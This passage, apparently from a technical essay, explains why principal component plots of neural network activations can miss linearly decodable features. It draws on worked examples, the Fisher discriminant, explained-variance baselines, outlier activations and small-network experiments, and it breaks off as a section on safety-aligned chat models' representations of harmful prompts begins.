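Jolliffe's textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (2002) illustrates the problem with two pairs of elongated clouds, where each cloud is a class. The clouds in one pair lie end to end, so their longest direction separates the classes, while those in the other lie side by side, so their longest direction contains no information about the classes. Jolliffe warns that PCA on the whole dataset, which is how activation plots are made, "will work well only if between-group variation dominates within-group variation". The round clouds above are an exception,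 since PC1 points along δ even when the between-class variance is small.

The difference between classes can also end up in a middle component. Suppose the within-class variances fall into two groups, one around 100 and one around 1. A direction in which the class means contribute a variance of 10 then ranks below the first group and above the second. *When are the most informative components for inference also the principal components?* (2013) finds that the leading components are the most informative when the noise variances fill a single interval, but middle components may be informative when those variances fill several.

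### An example in 100 dimensions

Suppose there are two equally large classes of activations in 100 dimensions. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variance 100 on the first axis, 25 on the second, 4 on each of the next 97 and 0.04 on the last. The class means differ only on the last axis, by 2.

The standard deviation on the last axis is √0.04 = 0.2, so the means are 10 standard deviations apart. A linear rule with its threshold halfway between them, 5 standard deviations from each mean, makes about three errors in ten million if the classes are normally distributed. Without assuming normality, the error rate is still at most 1 in 26 by Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far out on one side of its mean.

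PCA nevertheless ranks the last axis last. Its variance is 1.04, of which 0.04 comes from within the classes and ¼ × 2² = 1 from the distance between their means. The total over all axes is 100 + 25 + 388 + 1.04 = 514.04, so the last axis has 0.2% of the variance. The first two components have 24%, and the two classes have the same distribution on them. A plot of these components shows one elongated cloud with the two colours mixed, and any line through it classifies new points no better than chance. Keeping the first 99 of the 100 components would preserve 99.8% of the variance but lose all information about the classes. Some trained networks also have decodable features outside their leading components.

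The means would have to move much further apart to become visible in the plot:

| Distance between means | In standard deviations | Variance on the last axis | Share of total variance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.02% | 100th |
| 2 | 10 | 1.04 | 0.2% | 100th |
| 4 | 20 | 4.04 | 0.8% | 3rd |
| 10 | 50 | 25.04 | 4.7% | 2nd |
| 20 | 100 | 100.04 | 16.3% | 1st |

When the class means are 0.4 apart, the best rule is right 84% of the time, and when they are 2 apart, it is almost perfect. But the direction that separates the classes doesn't enter the first two components until the means are about 10 apart, or 50 standard deviations. That threshold depends on the variance of 25 along the second axis, which is unrelated to the classes.

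We can also move the difference of 2 between the class means from the last axis to the first, where the standard deviation is 10. PC1 now points exactly along the difference of means, but the means are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. The plot again shows one mixed cloud and captures 24.5% of the variance instead of 24.3%. The best linear rule in the full space is now right only 54% of the time. The two plots look nearly the same, so a researcher could not tell from them whether the best accuracy is 54% or almost 100%.

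Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would not fix the original example. Every axis would then have a variance of 1, and because the axes are uncorrelated, so would every other direction, leaving PCA no basis for ranking them. Brubaker and Vempala give a two-dimensional case in which the first coordinate is either −1 or 1 and the second is spread evenly between −√3 and √3. The points form two separate lines, but both coordinates have a variance of 1, so PCA cannot pick out the direction that separates them.

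This problem can sometimes be solved without labels. Brubaker and Vempala equalise the variances, give more weight to points near the centre, and then use the mean and covariance of the weighted points. They prove that, with enough samples, this finds a separating hyperplane for two normal classes that are far enough apart along some direction. In a simulation with 100 points from two normal classes, *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) compares PCA with four other label-free methods that look for features of the data other than high variance. All four find directions close to the best separating one, while PC1 points in a direction with no information about the groups. PCA misses these classes because it ranks directions by variance, not only because it ignores the labels.

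### The Fisher discriminant

If the labels are available, we can look for the direction that separates the classes best. Along a direction *w*, the class means are *w*·δ apart and the within-class variance is *w*′*Ww*. The Fisher discriminant, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, who introduced the method in 1936, maximises the ratio

*J*(*w*) = (*w*·δ)² / (*w*′*Ww*).

To find the maximum, we rescale the space so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction. Let *W*^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is *W*, let *W*^−½ be its inverse, and write *v* = *W*^½*w*. The ratio becomes (*v*·*W*^−½δ)² / |*v*|², which depends only on the angle between *v* and *W*^−½δ. It is largest when the two vectors point the same way. Converting back to the original space gives

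*w* ∝ *W*⁻¹δ.

The maximum of the ratio is Δ² = δ′*W*⁻¹δ. Its square root, the Mahalanobis distance Δ, is the number of within-class standard deviations between the means along the best direction. If both classes are normal with the same covariance and equally common, the lowest possible error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Boonstra, Kim and Young, 2025) notes that any other single direction has a higher error rate. Under the same assumptions, the log-odds of class A are a linear function of the activation with weights *W*⁻¹δ, so a logistic regression probe with enough data should find the same direction.

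The equation for the principal components has a similar form. If *a* is a component with eigenvalue λ, then *Wa* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*·δ)δ = λ*a*. Provided that *a* is not orthogonal to δ and λ is not an eigenvalue of *W*, solving for *a* gives

*a* ∝ (λ*I* − *W*)⁻¹δ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. On an axis of *W* with variance *w*ᵢ and a difference of means δᵢ, the Fisher discriminant has weight δᵢ/*w*ᵢ, while PC1 has weight δᵢ/(λ − *w*ᵢ). Since λ is larger than every *w*ᵢ for PC1, a higher within-class variance makes its weight larger, whereas it makes the Fisher weight smaller. For the same difference of means, PC1 therefore favours the noisiest axes and the Fisher discriminant the quietest. If λ is much larger than all the within-class variances, the denominators λ − *w*ᵢ are nearly equal, and PC1 points almost along δ.

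For a numerical comparison, take two equally common normal classes in two dimensions, with within-class variances of 100 and 1 and means that differ by 4 on both axes:

| Direction | Weights on the two axes | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | (1, 0.04) | 42% |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 35% |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.01, 1) | 2% |

PC1 explains 96% of the variance, but classifying points by their position along it is only slightly better than guessing. The difference of means also separates the classes poorly because it gives both axes equal weight, even though the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second. The difference of means has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant only if δ is an eigenvector of *W*, as in the 100-dimension example, where both point along the last axis.

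The Fisher discriminant needs a good estimate of *W*, which is hard to get for activations. With fewer inputs than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even with more inputs, its smallest eigenvalues tend to be too small, so inverting it gives too much weight to low-variance directions, as Jolliffe explains. A common remedy is to shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix before inverting it. The difficulty of estimating *W* is also a legitimate reason to drop low-variance components. If they are too noisy to estimate, a classifier may do better without them, even when they contain information about the classes.

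### How much each component contributes

The statistician Wei-Chien Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, examined the common practice of keeping only the components with the largest eigenvalues before looking for clusters. Chang proved that for two normal classes with the same covariance, these components do not necessarily contain the most information about the distance between the classes. The discriminating power of component *i*, which has direction *a*ᵢ and eigenvalue λᵢ, increases with

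θᵢ = (*a*ᵢ·δ)² / λᵢ.

Here *a*ᵢ and λᵢ come from the total covariance *S*, as they do in an ordinary PCA plot.

In the covariance split, the distance between the class means contributes *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*ᵢ·δ)² to the variance λᵢ along component *i*, so *p*(1 − *p*)θᵢ is the fraction of that variance that is between classes. PCA ranks components by total variance, but how well a component separates the classes on its own depends on this fraction. In the 100-dimension example, the fraction is 1/1.04 ≈ 96% for the last component and zero for the other 99. In the two-dimensional example, it is 4% for PC1 and 76% for PC2.

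The same quantity shows how well several components separate the classes together. If θ is the sum of the θᵢ over the components kept, the squared Mahalanobis distance in the space they span is

θ / (1 − *p*(1 − *p*)θ).

For the last component of the 100-dimension example, θ = 4/1.04 = 3.85, and the formula gives a squared distance of 100, or 10 standard deviations. With several components, the squared distance grows faster than the sum of their θᵢ, because the denominator shrinks towards zero as the sum increases. Two components that each separate the classes weakly can therefore separate them very well together.

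This happens in an example with 15 variables that Chang constructed. Scrucca (2015), in *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering*, generated 300 points from it, with about 20% in one class. The first two components did not show the clusters, and one needs the first and the last to see them. From the covariance matrix and means that Scrucca gives, one can calculate how far apart the classes are:

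| Components | Share of total variance | Distance between means in within-class standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.8% | 2.2 |
| Last | 1.2% | 2.5 |
| First and last | 12.0% | 9.9 |
| All 15 | 100% | 9.9 |

The second component contributes nothing, so the first two together still give a distance of 2.2. In a plot of the first component against the last, each class forms a thin, slanted strip. The strips lie side by side, and a slanted line separates them. They overlap on either axis alone, so looking at the components one at a time would miss most of this separation.

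Low-variance components have also mattered in real data. Jolliffe describes a remote sensing study of seven spectral bands in which the seventh component accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance but was important for distinguishing types of land cover. Chang also found that the scaling of the variables affects which components contain the information that separates the classes, so dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation may change which components separate them.

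If the labels are available, one can rank the components by how well they separate the classes. Boonstra and colleagues recommend ordering directions by the absolute value of the t-statistic, which divides the difference between the class means by its standard error. They tested this with several dimension reduction methods and found that it generally classified points more accurately than ordering by eigenvalue. When the classes have equal variances, the t-statistic gives the same order as θᵢ. Because this method uses the labels to choose components, some of those chosen may separate the classes only by chance.

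### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a two-component plot can hide the separation even if the activations vary equally in all directions. *Tractable Measure of Component Overlap for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2014) notes that the covariance for *K* classes splits into a within-class and a between-class part. The between-class part depends on all *K* means. After centring, the weighted sum of the means is zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the others. The means therefore span at most *K* − 1 dimensions, or nine for ten classes.

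Suppose that the classes are equally large and every pair of means is the same distance *D* apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. No direction within the space that the means span is special, so the between-class variance is the same in all *K* − 1 dimensions. To find its size, note that each mean has a squared distance of *D*²(*K* − 1)/(2*K*) from the centre. This is the total between-class variance, and dividing it by *K* − 1 gives *D*²/(2*K*) per dimension. Two components can therefore hold at most

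2/(*K* − 1)

of the between-class variance. For three classes this is all of it, for ten classes 22% and for 100 classes 2%. The plot reaches this limit only if both components lie entirely within the space of the means.

In the best case, the average squared distance between the ten means in the plot is 22% of its true value. If the within-class variation is the same in all directions, the nine dimensions spanned by the means have equal variance, and chance differences in the sample determine which two directions PCA plots. The plot could show the ten means evenly spaced around a circle, with neighbouring means only 0.2*D* apart. Classes that are 10 standard deviations apart in the full space would then be about 2 standard deviations from their neighbours and would overlap. Another plot, equally good by PCA's criterion, separates classes 1 and 2 by the full distance *D* on the first axis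 and classes 3 and 4 by *D* on the second, and places the other six means at the same point. Someone looking at that plot might conclude that the model distinguishes the first four classes but not the other six, although all ten are equally far apart.

The limit applies only when the class means are equidistant. If ten class means lie on a circle, they span only two dimensions, and two components can show all of the between-class variance. Refitting PCA on two classes at a time also avoids the limit, since two means differ along only one direction. If the variation within the classes is equal in all directions, PC1 will point along the difference between the two means. If it is unequal, PC1 may point elsewhere, for the reasons given above.

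## What explained variance fractions do and do not indicate

Researchers often print an explained variance fraction beside a PCA plot. The fraction measures how closely the plotted plane reproduces the activations, so a plot with a high fraction can still miss important structure, such as class separation. In the earlier 100-dimension example, the first two components explained 24% of the variance and showed no separation between the classes. Changing two numbers in that example raises the fraction to 97%, but the plot still doesn't separate the classes.

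### Reconstruction error and the label's share

The projection of an activation onto the plotted plane is also a point in the full space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from an activation to the mean is the squared distance from the projection to the mean plus the squared distance from the activation to its projection. Summed over all activations, this gives

explained fraction = 1 − (squared distances to the projections) / (squared distances to the mean).

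In the toy data, the squared distances to the mean add up to 132. Each of the six points lies √2 away from the plane of the first two components, so the squared distances to the projections add up to 12, and the first two components explain 1 − 12/132 = 90.9% of the variance.

This formula does not use class labels. The share of the variance that a label accounts for is instead the between-class variance *p*(1 − *p*)|δ|² divided by the total variance. In the toy data, this share is 2/22, or 9.1%, and the plot leaves out all of it.

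Neither number determines how well a linear rule can decode the label. The first three rows of the table are versions of the 100-dimension example. The fourth has two clouds of points in 1,000 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are 10 apart.

| Setting | First two components explain | Label accounts for | Best linear accuracy | Classes separate in the plot |
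|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variances 100 and 25 | 24.3% | 0.19% | almost 100% | no |
| Largest variances 10,000 and 2,500 | 97.0% | 0.008% | almost 100% | no |
| As in the first row, with the difference of means on the first axis | 24.5% | 0.19% | 54% | no |
| Round clouds | 2.6% | 2.4% | almost 100% | yes |

The two largest variances are a hundred times larger in the second row than in the first. The plane therefore explains nearly all of the variance, and the label's share is 25 times smaller. The last axis, where the classes differ, is unchanged, so the best rule is equally accurate in both rows. The first and third rows have the same label share but very different accuracies. In the fourth row, a plot that explains under 3% of the variance separates the classes almost perfectly, given enough inputs to estimate PC1. The plots by Zheng and colleagues also largely separate harmful from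 harmless questions, with explained variance as low as 23%.

A large label share guarantees some decodability. The within-class variance along δ cannot exceed the total within-class variance, so if two equally common classes account for a share η of the variance, their means are at least 2√(η/(1 − η)) within-class standard deviations apart. For normal classes with the same covariance, the best linear rule is right at least 84% of the time when the share is 50%. A share of 0.19% guarantees only 52% accuracy, and the actual accuracy can be anywhere between that and almost 100%.

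### Outlier dimensions

Variance depends on units. If we multiply the third number of every toy activation by 10, its variance rises from 9.6 to 960, and the two-component plot explains 99.8% of the variance instead of 90.9%. The plane where the first number equals the second still separates the classes.

Training can give some activation coordinates a much larger scale than others. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four older language models with 768-coordinate activations (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and found a few "rogue dimensions" with means far from zero and very high variance. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. Centring removes the effect of a large mean but does not reduce the variance.

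Timkey and van Schijndel computed distances between random pairs of tokens before and after dropping the highest-variance coordinates. In layers 7 to 10 of GPT-2, the distances without the top three coordinates explained less than 4% of the variation in the original distances. In the last layer of BERT, dropping five coordinates made almost no difference. PCA works with the squares of these distances, so in layers like GPT-2's 7 to 10, the leading components would mostly reflect the top three coordinates.

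A coordinate can have high variance without the model relying on it. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and found that those that dominated cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two activations are, had little effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch was milder in BERT. The highest-variance coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

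### Massive activations

Newer models have a more extreme version of the problem. A few tokens have activations with enormous values in a few coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes tokens whose activations are 10 to 100 times as long as any other token's. The first token of every text is one of them, and the paper reports that Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second, often a digit. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once such an activation appears, its direction stays nearly the same across inputs and later layers.

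The covariance split from the previous section shows why so few tokens can dominate PCA. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a massive activation, and treat these tokens as a class with *p* = 0.001. Let the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, and let the massive ones lie 100 units away in a fixed direction. The distance between the two groups contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 100² ≈ 10 to the variance, so PC1 explains about 91% of the total, regardless of how the ordinary tokens are arranged.

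Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, collected activations from the middle layer of ten models over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. PC1 explained from 70% of the variance (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). Leaving out the first position lowered the figure from 97% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

When PC1 holds most of the variance, a method can explain nearly all of the total and still reproduce the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rebuilt activations explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. If PC1 has a share *w* of the variance and the method reproduces it almost perfectly, dividing the overall unexplained fraction by 1 − *w* gives approximately the unexplained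 fraction outside PC1. The same arithmetic applies to plots. If PC1 explains 97% of the variance and PC2 explains 0.3%, a plot of the two explains 97.3%, but PC2 accounts for only a tenth of the variance outside PC1.

Probe accuracy need not change when the number of components needed to explain the variance does. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many components it takes to explain 50% to 95% of the variance at each layer of various language models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count drops sharply in the middle layers, where very few components explain even 95%, and rises again in the last layers. The drop coincides with outlier coordinates, whose largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B are 30 to 40. Linear probes for English grammatical form, such as singular or plural and past or present tense, still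 had an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 across the layers.

Li and Subramani found no such collapse in the Llama models, although Delisle and Tan's PC1 explained 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference probably comes from the choice of tokens. Li and Subramani read activations only at the words they wanted to classify, so they left out the special token at the start of the text, where Llama's massive activations are concentrated.

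Most class plots use one activation per input, usually at the last token, so the first token does not appear in them. If every input ends in the same kind of token, centring removes most of any large value the activations share. A massive activation is more likely to distort the plot when the plot pools all token positions, or when the chosen token has a massive activation for only some inputs. In the second case, PC1 separates those inputs from the rest, which bunch together.

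### Standardising and removing outliers

One remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which leaves each of 768 coordinates with 0.13% of the total variance. Three perfectly correlated rogue coordinates could then explain at most 0.4% between them. A large group of correlated coordinates can still dominate, and standardising also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise.

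Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by comparing the cosine similarity of word pairs with human ratings of how similar the words are. Standardising improved the agreement in nearly all layers of all four models, but not in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped less in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates kept their high variance. These results show that the outliers had obscured information about word meaning, but not that standardising will make any particular label visible in a PCA plot.

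Another option is to drop the tokens with massive activations. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, a rule based on activation length removes at most 0.4% of the tokens in four of five models and at most 0.9% in the fifth. A researcher can also remove PC1 from the activations, as Delisle and Tan did before training some of their autoencoders. For a plot, this means showing PC2 against PC3. Removing PC1 is safe only if it is unrelated to the label, and in Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets the top components were related to the label.

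Preprocessing steps such as standardising and centring change the total that the fraction is measured against. A plot of standardised activations that explains 15% of the variance may be no worse than a plot of raw activations that explains 95%. If the data is not centred, the fraction is a share of squared length instead of variance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that in uncentred data, a single token with a very long activation vector is enough to make the first direction dominate.

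### What noise explains

Even a low fraction should be compared with a baseline, because PCA finds directions of above-average variance in pure noise. If we draw 200 points in 4,096 dimensions, with every coordinate drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the centred points vary along only 199 components. Each component therefore explains 0.50% of the variance on average, not the 0.02% we would get by dividing by all 4,096 dimensions. The shares also differ by chance, and PCA orders the components from largest share to smallest. By a standard result of random matrix theory, the first component explains about (1 + √(199/4,096))² ≈ 1.49 times the average, or 0.75% of the variance.

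The baseline depends strongly on the number of inputs:

| Inputs in 4,096 dimensions | Average share per component | Share of PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | about 6% |
| 50 | 2.0% | about 2.5% |
| 200 | 0.50% | about 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | about 0.22% |

A two-component plot of 20 activations would explain 12% of the variance even if the activations were noise. Real activations are almost never as uniform as noise, so a fraction above this baseline shows only that the variance is uneven or that some coordinates are correlated.

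A stricter baseline is to permute the data to break up its correlations and run PCA again, as a reader suggests in the comments on *The purposeful drunkard*, an essay about misleading PCA plots. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the inputs keeps its variance and any outliers but removes its relation to the other coordinates. Components that explain more variance in the original data than in the shuffled copies reflect real correlations, though these may have nothing to do with the classes.

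### What a random walk explains

The noise baseline assumes independent points. When the points come from successive tokens, layers or training steps, each one may be the previous one plus a change. The first few components can then explain most of the variance even if every change is random.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out this case. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus an independent random step with a mean of zero. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost orthogonal to each other. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them, so the shape of the walk depends only on time. For a long walk of *n* steps, the score on component *k* at time *t* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*),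 and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²*k*²).

PC1 therefore explains 61% of the variance and PC2 explains 15%, for a total of 76%. The paper's text rounds the PC1 share to roughly 60% and the total to roughly 80%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The exact shares are still 61% and 15% for a random walk with only 33 positions, which is how many a 32-layer model has, counting the embedding step.

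The plot of PC2 against PC1 also looks orderly, with the points on a parabola because cos 2*x* = 2cos²*x* − 1. The PC1 score moves steadily from one end to the other, so if we colour the first half of the walk red and the second half blue, a vertical line separates the colours perfectly, even though the two halves differ only in when they occurred.

For this reason, *The purposeful drunkard* warns about plots of activations from layer to layer. The residual stream is a running sum, like a random walk. Someone who sees the parabola may conclude that one property grows with depth while another peaks in the middle layers, but random updates would produce the same curve.

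Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, at successive training steps and used a random projection to reduce them to 30,000 dimensions before running PCA. The share of variance each component explained resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift, where the drift adds variance to PC1. But if each step also pulls the position back towards a centre, the shares become more even once the walk is long enough, and if the pull is very strong, the positions become independent samples.

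A smooth curve can also reflect structure that the network uses. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the vectors for successive proton numbers form a helix in the leading components. Because PCA can produce such waves from data that contain none, they kept only the first few components, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network, which retained most of its accuracy. The plots also showed a split between even and odd numbers, which a random walk would not produce, and neither check relies on the explained variance fraction.

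### "Low-dimensional" activations

Papers often report how many components it takes to explain a given fraction of the variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), for instance, treats this count as the number of dimensions that a model effectively uses. A count that is small relative to thousands of dimensions can still be well above two, so it doesn't necessarily support a two-component plot.

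In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 models with 124 million to 24 billion parameters and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Nearly all the variance was often explained by fewer components than 10% of the dimensions, which means fewer than 410 components for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Their plot for physics abstracts uses a threshold of 90% of the variance. The component counts may be somewhat low, because the paper doesn't mention subtracting the mean before decomposing the data matrix.

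Saglam and colleagues caution that the remaining components are "not necessarily redundant". The leading components seemed to reflect broad facts, such as whether a text is about physics. When they read the abstracts with extreme scores on lower components, they found vocabulary from particular subfields, such as condensed matter or particle physics. They inspected the abstracts manually and did not test this systematically, but a plot of the first two components could well fail to show differences between subfields.

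One paper left out two-dimensional plots on the grounds that "standard techniques often distort high-dimensional geometry". Instead, it tested each pair of fields for a separating hyperplane in the full space. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, all 15 pairs were linearly separable.

### Distances between points

The explained variance fraction helps readers judge how far to trust the distances in a plot. For any set of *n* points, the sum of the squared distances between all pairs is *n* times the sum of the squared distances to the mean. The fraction therefore equals the share of the summed squared distances between points that the plot keeps. At 97%, the root-mean-square distance between points in the plot is 98% of its true value. At 23%, the lowest figure in the plots by Zheng and colleagues, it is 48%.

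Projection never increases the distance between two points, so points that are far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the full space, however low the explained variance fraction is. Points that look close together may still be far apart in the full space, especially when the fraction is low, because more of the variance then lies along components the plot omits.

The fraction is an average over all pairs of points, so a plot can keep much less of the squared distance between some pairs. In the example with one massive activation per 1,000 tokens, 0.2% of the pairs hold 91% of the summed squared distances, so the plot could reach 91% while misplacing all the ordinary tokens relative to each other. In the toy data, the plot keeps 90.9% overall. It shows every distance within a class exactly, because points in the same class have identical PC3 scores, so all of the loss is in distances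 between classes. The plot keeps only 67% of the squared distance between a1 and b1, which are in different classes but have the same PC1 score.

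## Experiments in which decodable features are missing from the leading components

The algebra shows that a linear rule can perfectly decode a label that is not visible in the first two components, but it does not show whether trained networks produce such activations. The clearest evidence that they do comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers choose what the network must compute and can check that it does. There is less evidence from language models, and it is harder to interpret.

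### An easy and a hard feature in one network

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to report two features of a list of bits. The easy feature is the value of one bit. The hard feature is 1 if the sum of four other bits is odd and 0 if it is even. The remaining bits are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them. The two features are statistically independent, and each is 1 for half of the inputs.

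The network has four hidden layers, the last with 64 units. Each of the two outputs is a logistic regression on the activations of those units, so it is a linear probe trained together with the rest of the network. After training, both outputs are correct on all held-out inputs. Both features are therefore linearly decodable from the last hidden layer, and for each feature a hyperplane separates the held-out activations by class.

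Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in this layer each feature accounts for. For a feature with two values, this is the label's share of the variance, discussed in the previous section. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. With a tenfold difference in variance, the class means are about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far apart for the easy feature. For normal classes with equal covariance, a 5% share alone guarantees only 59% accuracy, but the network classifies the hard feature perfectly.

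In a plot of the first two components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Inputs with odd and even sums are mixed within each cluster. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

To test what the leading components contain, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first few components of the activations and passed the result to the output layer. With two components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the leading components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

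The exact position of the hard feature varies. In separate plots, a network with one easy feature separates the hard one along PC3, which suggests three components should be enough. The two results may come from different trained networks. The test also reuses the output weights the network learned with all 64 dimensions available, so a probe refitted on three components might do better.

Each added easy feature pushes the hard one down by about one component. The hard feature separates along PC4 with two easy features, PC5 with three and PC6 with four. The nonlinear method t-SNE shows the hard feature more clearly than PCA does when there is one easy feature, but with four, the hard feature is difficult to see in t-SNE too. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a model that computes hundreds or thousands of features, the easier ones would hide some of the complex but important ones in any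 typical visualisation.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network uses the 5% of variance linked to the hard feature by changing the activations. For each feature, they computed the difference between the class means and added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving activations along the easy feature's difference flipped the easy output for every input and never changed the hard output. Moving them along the hard feature's difference flipped only the hard output, unless the change was extremely large. The hard output flipped with smaller changes than the easy output, as expected if the hard feature's class means are closer together. The direction missing from the plot therefore controls one of the network's two outputs.

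Examining individual units instead of principal components can also miss the hard feature, because most units in the same layer respond mainly to the easy one. Even the units that carry information about the hard feature tend to have more of their variance explained by the easy feature.

### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

Even before training, a linear rule can read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, because some information about each input bit survives the random initial weights. The network learns to output the easy feature almost immediately, while the hard feature takes much longer. To test whether this order explains the gap in variance between the two features, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted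 for more variance.

The easy feature's variance also keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature is improving fastest. Learning the hard feature therefore makes the easy feature dominate the activations even more. A researcher who compared plots from before and after this stage could miss that the network had learned the hard feature.

A second cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network could compute it by combining "at least one" with "not both", or by combining "the first but not the second" with "the second but not the first". These intermediate results produce different patterns of activations. Some of the variance related to the four hard bits may therefore follow particular combinations of bits instead of whether their sum is odd, and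 colouring a plot by the final label would not reveal it.

To count this variance, Lampinen and colleagues gave each possible pattern of the relevant bits its own indicator variable (16 for four bits) and measured how much of the variance the indicators explained together. This captures even nonlinear functions of the bits, because any function of them is a weighted sum of the indicators. A large gap remained when the network learned both features at the same time, but it disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then had slightly more variance. Together, learning order and the variety of possible encodings explain most of the difference.

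Rare features also explained less variance than common ones when the easy and hard features each came in a common version, present in 50% of inputs, and a rare version, present in 10%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they receive more updates during training. Part of the difference, however, comes from the factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the between-class variance. Because of this factor, a rare feature would account for only 36% as much variance as a common one even if its class means were equally far apart.

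These imbalances can also affect a probe that has access to every dimension. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label about which both features were equally informative. When the label was strongly related to the features, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. This is consistent with the perfect accuracy on the hard feature, because the original output had to predict that feature alone. When a label correlates with two features, however, a probe may rely on the one with more variance.

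### When the simpler feature does not dominate

The simpler feature most often accounted for more of the variance, but there were exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour, the easiest of the three, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have extra connections that carry earlier layers' output forward, shape accounted for the most, even though these networks learned colour first and shape last. When the images also contained two irrelevant objects and the labels had only two values, colour and texture accounted for more of the variance in ResNets than shape did.

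In the small networks for bits, the result also depended on the training method. Without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, the easy feature had more variance under every optimiser tested. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance, but only once training had converged. Before then, the easy feature still dominated the variance, even though the network already classified the hard one quite well.

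In transformers, several factors affected how much variance a feature explained. Lampinen and colleagues used transformers with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one after another. In one task, the models answered questions about strings of nested brackets. The type of the first bracket, the simplest feature, explained the most variance just before the decoder's output, while the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder's last layer. In a task about English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because a feature with more possible answers needs more directions. Features whose answers the decoder produced earlier also tended to explain more variance.

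Because of these exceptions, a researcher can't correct a plot by assuming that the first components show the simple features and the later ones the complex features. The order depends on the architecture, the layer, the training method and the form of the answers. In all of these cases, though, the amount of variance a feature explains is a poor guide to whether the network computes it.

The networks in these experiments are much smaller than current language models, and their tasks are artificial. The 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues cites a study that found similar patterns in an image classifier trained on natural photographs, but that classifier is not a language model either.

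### Harmful and benign prompts in Gemma

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) noticed a similar case in their plots of how chat models represent harmful and benign prompts. They took the activation at the last token and last layer and fitted PCA on both kinds of prompts together. For Llama2-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the two kinds separated fairly clearly in the first two components.

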